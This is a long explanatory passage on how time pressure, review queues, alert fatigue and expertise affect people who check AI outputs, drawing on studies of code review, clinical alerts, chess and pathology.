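The drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a bound, can illustrate how forgetting and anchoring combine. Suppose the doctor's evidence has taken her halfway to the right answer (z = 0.5, with v = 1 and a = 1). An interruption makes her forget half of that evidence, and advice moves her 0.3 towards the AI's answer. These values are invented, and they give the following results:

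| Interruption | Position afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 97% |
| Unrelated, half the evidence forgotten | 0.25 | 94% |
| Wrong advice, nothing forgotten | 0.20 | 93% |
| Wrong advice, half the evidence forgotten | −0.05 | 87% |
| Right advice, half the evidence forgotten | 0.55 | 97% |

Forgetting raises the error rate by about 3 percentage points and wrong advice raises it by about 4, but together they raise it by about 10. Correct advice brings accuracy back to 97%, so a study in which the AI is nearly always right could miss the effect of forgetting entirely. None of the programming experiments planted wrong suggestions, so they can't show whether people catch fewer of an AI's mistakes when it interrupts them.

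Memory for goals also suggests that people may return to the AI's idea instead of their own. When the doctor resumes, she has just read the suggestion, while her own half-formed view has been fading since the interruption began. The suggestion may also still be on the screen as a cue. The experiments on proactive assistants haven't tested this extension of the theory.

Some evidence suggests that people examine unrequested suggestions less closely. In Pu's experiment, programmers spent an average of 34.5 seconds interpreting each response from the assistant that waited for requests, but under 20 seconds with the proactive ones. In Kuo and colleagues' study, developers took 101.4 seconds to accept or copy code from chats they had started and 45.4 seconds in chats the assistant had prompted. Both teams interpret the shorter times as greater efficiency, since the suggestions matched what people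 were already doing. The suggestions may also have been simpler, or people may have checked them less. One of Pu's programmers described "paying less attention to what exactly was being written", and others worried that they no longer understood their code.

Waiting for a breakpoint could reduce both problems. A developer who gets a review after a commit has little to forget and has already formed a view of the code, as people do when they make a judgment before seeing advice. The delay is harmless when the person can still change the decision, as a developer can by revising a commit. But a nurse can't take back an injection, so a warning about the dose has to come before the injection, even if it makes the nurse lose their place.

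## What happens when AI outputs arrive faster than people can check them?

A developer who gets an AI's review just after a commit can give it their full attention, but only if they have time to read it before the next one arrives. Whether they do depends on utilisation, the share of available working time that the incoming items demand:

utilisation = arrival rate × time to check one item

Suppose an AI system sends a reviewer 40 outputs an hour, and each takes two minutes to check. That makes 80 minutes of work every hour, a utilisation of 1.33. The reviewer can check only 30 outputs an hour. They could leave the other ten for later, but 80 would be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. They could skip ten every hour. Or they could cut each check to 90 seconds, which would let them keep up if they never paused. To spend only 70% of their time checking, they would have to cut each check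 to 63 seconds.

### Falling behind with time to spare

Reviewers can fall behind even when utilisation is below 1, because outputs often arrive in bunches and nobody can save up the idle minutes in between. In the simplest queueing model, outputs arrive at random and checking times vary widely. The average wait before a check begins is then:

average wait = average checking time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

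If each check takes two minutes, the average output waits 2 minutes when the checker is busy 50% of the time, about 5 minutes at 70%, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%.

A draft report can wait 38 minutes, but a moving car can't. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers a team of people who take remote control of automated vehicles when necessary. A vehicle that needs help while every supervisor is busy goes unsupervised. Let A be the rate at which vehicles need help multiplied by the average time a supervisor spends on each one. With k supervisors, the share of requests that go unanswered is:

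share unanswered = (A^k / k!) / (1 + A + A² / 2! + … + A^k / k!)

With A = 0.7, a lone supervisor misses 41% of requests, two supervisors miss 13% and three miss 3%. The lone supervisor is still busy only 41% of the time, because missed requests are not held for later. The formula also assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another, so it underestimates the share of requests missed when, for example, heavy rain causes many vehicles to need help at once.

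### Skipping some checks or hurrying all of them

A reviewer with 40 outputs an hour and time for 30 proper checks has to decide whether to skip ten outputs or hurry all 40. Researchers who study visual inspection often assume that each second of searching has the same chance of revealing a fault. The chance of finding it within t seconds is then:

P(found) = 1 − exp(−t / m)

Here m is the average time it takes to find a fault. The table uses invented values, with faults in four of the 40 outputs. In the middle column, m is 60 seconds. In the last column, the reviewer first needs 60 seconds to understand each output, and then m is 30 seconds, so a two-minute check is equally effective in both columns.

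| Policy | Faults found per hour if searching starts at once | Faults found per hour if understanding takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Check 30 outputs for 120 seconds each | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Check all 40 for 90 seconds each | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Check all 40 for 63 seconds each | 2.6 | 0.4 |

A reviewer who can start searching immediately does best with 90-second checks, because the last 30 seconds of a longer check rarely reveal anything new. A reviewer who needs a minute to understand each output does slightly better by skipping ten outputs, and gets almost nothing from 63-second checks. The second case probably describes reviewing code or a long medical report better than it describes spotting scratches on a metal part.

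The table assumes that the reviewer skips outputs at random. Skipping would work much better if they could tell which outputs were safe.

### Machine-paced workers and vehicle supervisors

Factory inspectors had this problem long before people checked AI outputs. *The Effect of Speed of Working on Industrial Inspection Accuracy* (Drury, 1973) found that inspectors detected fewer faults when they had less time per item.

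Machine-paced work also seems to be stressful. In *Social Psychological and Neuroendocrine Stress Reactions in Highly Mechanised Work*, Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström (1978) compared 14 sawmill workers in machine-paced jobs with 10 workers at the same mill who had more freedom. The machine-paced workers had higher levels of stress hormones. Their jobs were also more restricted in other ways, so pace may not explain the whole difference.

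In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. They performed significantly worse and were less aware of what was happening with 16 missiles than with fewer. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops noticeably once a person is busy more than 70% of the time, the source of the 70% load in the opening example.

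The same arithmetic limits how many AI agents one person can supervise. Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes and its output then takes 10 minutes to check. Each agent then needs 10 of every 30 minutes, or a third of a person's time, so three agents would fill the whole day. At 70% load, the person could supervise only two.

This calculation treats checking time as fixed. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) points out that people's efficiency varies with arousal and fatigue, so it may depend on how busy they have recently been. This can make an overload worse. A reviewer who gets 25 outputs an hour and spends two minutes on each has a utilisation of 0.83. If fatigue slows each check to 2.4 minutes, utilisation reaches 1 and the reviewer has no time left to recover.

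*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes a system that gives operators a rest when their recent utilisation, u, rises above a threshold. The length of the rest is:

rest = τ × ln(u / u_opt)

u_opt is the utilisation at which the operator works best, and τ sets how quickly utilisation falls during a rest. If u is 0.9, u_opt is 0.7 and τ is ten minutes, the operator rests for about two and a half minutes. The formula comes from a mathematical model of an operator, so it isn't evidence that such rests improve decisions.

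### A company that doubled its output

Some of the best evidence on what people do when AI overloads them comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the main codebase.

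By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level because there were also more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers would have needed more than twice as much time in total to give each one the same care.

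Reviewers didn't give each one the same care, at least by the measures that He and colleagues could extract from the company's records:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

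These shares don't account for growth in total volume. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to the same two periods, the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

People therefore commented on more code than before, but there were also more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that most people did only so much detailed reviewing and approved the extra pull requests quickly. However, a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing to correct.

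The company also built up a backlog. He and his colleagues measured how long merged pull requests took from first commit to merge. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth took more than about 66 hours. That threshold then fell because more pull requests bypassed detailed human review. Among pull requests that received a human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in volume.

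Reviewers seem to have given AI-written code no less attention than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Scrutiny fell mainly because of the total volume.

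### What revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in the quality of the company's code. They describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell gradually from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests, whereas they should have become more common if reviewers had started approving a lot of obviously broken code.

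The merge rate is weak evidence, because reviewers help determine it. If they become more lenient, more bad code gets merged and the merge rate looks healthy.

The revert rate is better evidence, but it depends on people noticing faults. If 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. It is still 1% if 4% of changes are faulty but developers notice and revert only a quarter of them. People at this company reviewed a smaller share of changes than before, so they could have missed more faults. The revert rate also doesn't measure problems that build up gradually, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

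Developers can also correct a fault by making a new change instead of reverting the old one. In a model that compared developers with themselves, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level with AI use as heavy as in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of their own AI-written changes than after their other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may just have been busier.

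Even if the number of faults really didn't rise, this wouldn't show that reviewers were as careful as before. The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, the AI may have written better code, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. In any of these cases, people could deliberate less without the code getting worse.

### What reviewers say about the load

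For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590, about 9% of those invited. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. Reviewing felt more mentally draining to 56%, while 24% disagreed.

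Some of the pressure came from colleagues. One developer said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review." Others mentioned managers who assumed that AI had made the whole job faster and didn't account for the time reviewing takes.

Reviewers also found it harder to decide which code needed less attention. They used to look less closely at changes from colleagues who usually wrote reliable code. Now they often don't know whether colleagues have read the code they submit, and one interviewee said that every change needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. In terms of the earlier example, reviewers have more outputs to skip and know less about which ones are safe to skip.

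Using AI to review code hasn't clearly solved the problem. In the survey, 78% of developers who answered said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder, perhaps because people turn to AI when they are already overwhelmed. The speedup may also have been too small to offset the extra volume. Someone who checks each change 30% faster but gets twice as many still has about 1.5 times as much work (2 / 1.3).

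*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers who supervise coding agents delegated review to other agents more than any other part of supervision. Many still looked at the work after several rounds of agent review because they thought people and agents catch different kinds of errors. If the agents remove routine problems first, reviewing takes up less of the person's capacity, but the person still has to understand whatever is left.

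The best-known survey on supervising AI comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) reports the results from 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. BCG uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity.

According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, 14% of the workers who used AI reported brain fry. Workers who had to supervise AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Those with brain fry reported 39% more major errors. Self-reported productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell with four or more.

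All of these figures, including those for errors, are self-reported. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the survey asked whether people had *ever* experienced this fatigue, so the 14% doesn't show how many experience it regularly. People with demanding jobs may also use more AI tools and make more errors for reasons unrelated to the tools. The survey is consistent with supervising many agents being tiring, but it can't show that adding a fourth tool makes anyone less productive.

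### Approval prompts and alert fatigue

AI agents ask people to approve actions as well as finished work. A coding agent may stop several times during a task to ask permission to run a command or open a file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use such agents. They recruited participants through social media, referrals and an online platform, so the results may not represent developers in general.

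Most respondents (83%) said agents had reduced their workload. But 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that reviewing code line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produced. Both can be true because an agent can take over several hours of easy typing and leave one hour of difficult checking.

Some 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely. People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to say this than the others (61% versus 67%), and the difference could be chance.

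Knowing the risks didn't seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. Of the people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give agents more freedom may still hear about more problems, so the gap doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless.

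Hospitals have had a similar problem for much longer. Software that checks prescriptions warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses, and many of the warnings are irrelevant to the patient. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings after receiving many of them, especially irrelevant ones. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

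A high override rate alone doesn't show that doctors have stopped thinking. Suppose five of every 100 alerts matter. A doctor who accepts exactly those five overrides 95% of alerts and makes no mistakes. Another who accepts five at random has the same override rate but misses, on average, 4.75 of the five that matter.

Researchers therefore need to judge the overrides individually. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about 53% of alerts and that about 53% of those overrides were appropriate. The medical students in Lyell's prescribing experiment went ahead despite a correct alert in only 8.3% of scenarios, but they saw only nine scenarios each and hadn't spent years dismissing alerts.

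The number of alerts matters as well as their accuracy. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017), Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and also less likely when more of the reminders were repeats. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to have more complicated problems, so some of the decline may be due to clinicians sensibly choosing what to deal with first.

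Alert fatigue could affect AI approvals in the same way. After an agent has asked permission for 50 harmless commands, a developer has little reason to read the 51st carefully, and approving it unread will usually turn out fine. The habit is hard to break because the developer gets almost no feedback until an approval causes harm. Wu and colleagues found that people who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve risky commands without looking. Seeing specific changes may help people notice problems, or careful people may check both the changes and the commands.

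### Approvals that take seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal company documents, so they could hardly have checked anything. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

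Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system, PxDx, sped up payments to doctors by checking the codes on common, low-cost procedures against its coverage policies. It also said that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. According to Cigna, PxDx doesn't use AI, so the case is evidence about how people approve automated decisions in bulk, not about AI specifically.

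The second case is more disputed and had far more serious consequences. In 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One of them said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

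The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. The two sides disagree about whether the system was AI and how people checked its results. The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection, not a measured average.

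At the reading speed used earlier, 240 words a minute, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds and about 80 in 20 seconds. Nobody can weigh a medical file or the evidence against a suspected militant in that time unless they or someone else has already examined it.

But a short average review time doesn't prove that any particular decision was wrong, or that nobody looked at any of the cases. The average would also be 1.2 seconds if doctors submitted 95% of denials in bulk at 0.2 seconds each and spent about 20 seconds on each of the rest. The quality of a bulk decision depends almost entirely on the rule behind it. If a claim has the wrong code and the coverage policy clearly excludes it, a doctor who spends ten minutes on it may also deny it. If the patient needed the test for a reason the code doesn't capture, the rule won't account for it, and a doctor who hasn't opened the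 file won't notice.

What the person checks also matters. If the officer's account is accurate, confirming that a target was a man could reveal an error only when the target was a woman, and even a long check of that kind couldn't reveal that the system had mistaken a civilian man for a militant. To find out how many decisions in a case like this are wrong, someone with enough time and access to the full evidence would have to re-examine a random sample. Appeals are a poor substitute because a person killed in an air strike can't appeal, and many people whose claims an insurer denies never do.

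## Does expertise protect people who must decide quickly with AI?

Experts can sometimes judge a familiar situation almost at a glance. A radiologist, for example, may spot a fracture before a trainee has found the right part of the image. If experts need less time to reach a good judgment, a fast AI system should harm them less, because they can form their own view before they read its answer or before the next answer arrives.

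### How experts decide without comparing options

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe research from the 1980s on fireground commanders, who direct firefighting crews and often have no time to weigh several plans. The commanders usually thought of only one option, although Klein and his colleagues had expected them to narrow their choice to two and compare them.

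Klein's explanation is recognition-primed decision making. A commander matches the fire to patterns learned over more than a decade, and a plausible plan comes to mind. He then imagines carrying it out. If he realises that the floor could collapse under a crew going in through the back door, he changes the plan or considers the next one. He acts on the first plan that seems to work.

Experts recognize a situation almost instantly, but testing a plan mentally takes them time and effort, so a deadline can still do harm. Suppose a fire commander's first plan is sound in 90% of fires, and he catches 70% of the bad plans by testing them mentally. He then acts on a bad first plan in 3% of fires, compared with 10% if he has no time for the test.

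An AI system can also supply the first option an expert considers. A doctor who sees a suggested diagnosis before examining the patient may test that diagnosis instead of one from her own experience. Experts who work from a first option often consider no others, so their decisions depend heavily on how good that option is and whether they still test it.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and he and Klein expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain regular cues that indicate what is going on, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them, usually through practice with good feedback.

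Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they recognise infections. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the cues, including some that were missing from the medical literature. Stock traders have plenty of practice, but public information about a share contains few cues to its future price, because the current price already reflects that information.

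Kahneman and Klein point out that a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one, and that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. An expert who feels sure after five seconds may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who feels unsure.

Expertise can also vary from task to task within a single job. A 1992 review by James Shanteau listed professions in which experienced people performed well and others in which they performed badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

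Where the conditions hold, expertise seems to help quick judgments more than slow ones. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports two experiments, one about basketball and one about telling real designer handbags from fakes. In both, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well. The researchers deliberately chose judgments that are hard to break into parts, so the results don't show that experts can skip analysis on every task.

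### How much time pressure harms chess players

Chess meets both conditions. The board shows everything a player needs, every game ends in a clear result, and a computer can measure how good each move was. By one estimate, masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* cites Adriaan de Groot's observation that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes.

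Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared masters with weaker players in normal and speed chess. As they expected, the quality of masters' moves dropped less at speed, a prediction they based on masters' greater reliance on recognition. But two grandmasters had rated the moves subjectively, and according to Gobet, critics objected that these ratings failed to distinguish masters from much weaker players even in normal games. If the ratings missed such a large difference in skill, they may also be a poor measure of how much each group's play worsened under time pressure.

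Gobet and Simon took their evidence from Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, who sometimes played four to eight strong opponents at once. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) reports that this lowered his rated skill only slightly. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas dispute the word "slightly" in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), because a drop of 100 rating points would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. Under the standard rating formula, a player who drops 100 points below an equal opponent can expect to score 36% instead of 50%:

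expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(100/400)) = 0.36

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to judge grandmasters' moves in slow and fast games. They studied hundreds of games by the same 23 players, according to the summary in Chabris, *Selected Publications*. The players had about three minutes per move in slow games and less than 30 seconds in fast ones. Blunders, generally moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's best choice, rose from 5.02 per 1,000 moves in slow games to 6.85 in fast ones. If blunders occur independently, a player's chance of making at least one in 40 moves rises from about 18% to 24%.

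Gobet argues that this loss is small for a sixfold cut in time, and that blunders should have risen by much more than 36.5% if grandmasters depended mainly on calculating ahead. But calculating ahead brings diminishing returns. If a player considers three possible moves at every step, each further step takes about three times as long, so six times as much time allows fewer than two extra steps. Blunders could therefore rise only modestly even if calculation matters a great deal.

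Gobet's other objections are stronger. The program caught only gross mistakes, but top players often lose by accumulating small ones, so speed could harm their play more than the study found. The study also included no weaker players, so it cannot show whether speed harms grandmasters less than weaker players.

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that players' performance in whole games with under 5% of the normal time accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their overall skill, a correlation of about 0.9. Players therefore keep much the same ranking when hurried, but the correlation doesn't show how well they play, and everyone could be playing far worse than they do at normal speed.

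Van Harreveld and colleagues found that skill predicted the winner less well as time limits got tighter, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They conclude that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Time pressure may instead add random mistakes on both sides, which would make upsets more common even if both players' moves got worse by the same amount.

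Moxley and colleagues (2012) had chess players think aloud about tactical problems, then used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the move they finally chose. Both experts and less skilled players improved on their first ideas, for easy problems as well as hard ones.

The very best players may be an exception in some positions. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy and colleagues, 2022) tested 34 players, who chose a move quickly and then had more time to decide. Less skilled players chose better moves without time pressure, while the strongest group did about equally well either way. That group had only about ten people, so the study could have missed a moderate decline under time pressure.

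Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the test with 92 players who were mostly less skilled. Each player saw four positions and had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to suggest others and four minutes to settle on the best. In the 2022 study, players' first ideas were better than their later ones. In the repeat, this difference was small and could have been due to chance. Players in the repeat kept their first idea in only 37.3% of cases. Stronger players also thought of more moves than weaker players, although the researchers had predicted they would think of fewer.

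On the repeat study's scale of expert ratings, moves averaged 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it. Without time pressure, the average rose from 2.22 to 3.11 in tactical positions, which require exact calculation of immediate threats, and from 2.41 to 2.75 in strategic positions, which depend more on long-term plans. Raab and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the quick choices were no worse, because a further analysis of the differences found no significant effects. The study used only four positions, so it provides little evidence about which kinds of decision suffer most.

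Experts also know when to slow down. Silicon Canals describes a 2026 study of 20 grandmasters, seven of them world champions, who seemed to spend more time on positions that needed more thought. They still blundered more under serious time pressure. In a separate study of about 200 million online chess moves, masters sometimes gained more from extra time than less experienced players did.

A fixed countdown for each case makes an expert's skill at dividing time among cases useless. Suppose a doctor has one minute for four cases, three that need 5 seconds each and one that needs 45. A doctor who controls the pace can give each case the time it needs. A countdown of 15 seconds per case also adds up to a minute, but it gives the hard case only a third of the time it needs.

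### Pathologists with a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues tested pathology experts who received AI advice with and without a ten-second countdown. In both conditions, the experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates. If the cases were independent, the data would be compatible with the countdown raising or lowering that rate by about 4 percentage points, so the equal rates are weak evidence that time pressure made no difference. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research on automation bias found similar rates, between 6% and 11%.

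The experts gave the AI's estimates slightly but statistically significantly more weight with the countdown than without it. In the cases where wrong advice overturned a right answer, the weight rose from 0.58 to 0.65, and the estimates were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure made automation bias more severe, but they only compared averages and didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. It could be, because the individual errors varied so much that the 8.37-point gap between the averages is only about 1.35 times its standard error, treating the 38 cases as independent.

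The experts crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as reluctance to follow advice that contradicted their own judgment. A better measure would divide those 67 by the number of estimates in which the expert initially disagreed with the AI, since experts who already agreed with it had no reason to switch.

These results don't show whether expertise protected anyone, because the study had no novices and Rosbach's team reported the results for pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff together. Medical students given the same images and countdown might have lost much more accuracy, or about the same.

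Expertise may also have been of little help in this task. Pathologists have no standard protocol for estimating the percentage of tumour cells and get no formal training in it, and their estimates vary widely. The cells provide real cues, but pathologists rarely learn the true percentage, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition may not hold. The same pathologists might resist wrong advice better when deciding whether a sample contains cancer, since further tests often show whether they were right.

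The study's setting could have affected how carefully participants worked as well as how skillfully. They were unpaid volunteers who worked online without the patient's clinical background, and the researchers suggest that they may have been less diligent than they are at work.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, which analysed estimates from 28 pathology experts, linked more professional experience to less reliance on the AI. That link concerns reliance in general, so it doesn't show that experience reduced the effect of the countdown. Relying less on the AI is also not always better, because the AI improved the experts' average accuracy.

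### Experienced and inexperienced people with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) directly compared radiologists with different levels of experience in their mammography experiment, though they didn't vary time pressure. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
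| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Because the radiologists always had a suggestion, we can't tell how much of the difference in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions arose because wrong ones misled them and how much because right ones helped them. The size of the most experienced group's advantage is also uncertain because the group had only five people.

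In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) also found that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI support. Faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that neither experience, specialist training nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how AI affected a radiologist's performance. This is compatible with the mammography result because the overall effect of AI combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and experience may change the two in opposite directions.

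Experiments that compare novices and experts, with and without time pressure and with both right and wrong AI advice, are hard to find, but the drift-diffusion model suggests what to look for. An expert in the model learns more from each glance at the evidence, so the drift is stronger. The table uses the earlier invented values, with a drift of 1 for a novice and 2 for an expert, and a head start of 0.3 towards the wrong answer when the advice is wrong.

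| | Unhurried (a = 1) | Hurried (a = 0.5) | Loss from hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, no advice | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| Expert, no advice | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| Novice, wrong advice | 77% | 38% | 39 points |
| Expert, wrong advice | 94% | 56% | 38 points |

The expert is more accurate than the novice in every row, and when each works alone, hurrying reduces the expert's accuracy less. With wrong advice, however, hurrying reduces the expert's accuracy almost as much as the novice's. Experts could therefore cope well with deadlines in a chess-style experiment without AI and still be vulnerable when a machine gives them a wrong answer first.

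This result depends on the values chosen for the model. With a drift of 3, the expert's loss falls to 28 points. The loss would also fall if experts gave the advice less weight, which would shorten the head start. An experiment would need to measure both how well experts read the evidence and how far the advice moves them, because expertise could change either.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

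A person can be an expert in a subject and a beginner with the AI system that advises them. A pathologist may know a great deal about tumours without knowing that a particular program overcounts them in one kind of tissue. Her expertise helps her notice that an estimate looks wrong, but when she doesn't have time to check every estimate, knowing the program helps her decide which ones to check.

The participants in the pathology experiment knew pathology but were new to the AI tool, and they practised on only three images before the first round. The AI was a real model that the researchers had trained on one collection of images and used mostly on others, so it was highly accurate on about half of the slides and made many errors on the rest. Pathologists who had used it for months might have learned to recognise the slides that were difficult for it, but the experiment can't show how they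 would perform.

Learning a tool's weaknesses can take a long time because good tools make few mistakes. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time. A user has a 36% chance of seeing no errors in the first 20 outputs (0.95^20), and needs 200 outputs on average to see ten. If the user finds out whether the AI was right in only one case out of ten, seeing ten errors takes 2,000 outputs on average. By then, the developer may have replaced the model with one that makes different mistakes.

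People can also learn the wrong lesson from long experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

Feedback about an AI can be misleading. Suppose a bank's software flags a payment as fraud, and an analyst agrees and closes the account. If the bank records the case as confirmed fraud, the software will appear to have been right even if the customer was innocent. After a thousand such cases, the analyst may feel like an expert on the software without having learned when it fails. Faster work makes this worse if it leaves no time to follow up on closed cases.

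Familiarity with an aid can increase people's reliance on it without making that reliance more accurate. In Rice's experiment, students who learned to comply with an aid under pressure kept complying out of habit.

### Why expert recognition may not work on AI text

Most of the evidence on expert intuition comes from experts looking directly at a situation, such as a fire, a patient or a chessboard. Someone who reads an AI-written report sees a description instead, which contains different cues.

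Recognition skills are often narrow. In *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) found that chess experts outperformed novices at visual search only when the task was related to chess. By analogy, a doctor who can recognise a sick patient at a glance may not be able to spot a wrong summary of that patient's records as easily. The experiment didn't test reading, so it is only a reason to doubt that the skill carries over.

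Experts learn to judge the reliability of colleagues' work partly by how it is written. An experienced lawyer who reads a memo with misused terms and missing steps may suspect that its author doesn't understand the case. Such cues work because people who know less about a subject usually write about it less well. A language model can present a wrong argument in the same confident, well-organised prose as a right one, so good writing is a much weaker sign of accuracy in its output. Experts who still rely on that sign will trust the output too much, and they are most likely to rely on it when they have no time for other checks.

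A report that reads smoothly can also make readers too confident. Confidence depends partly on how well the information fits together, so a false but consistent summary may be more convincing than a true one that leaves some details unexplained.

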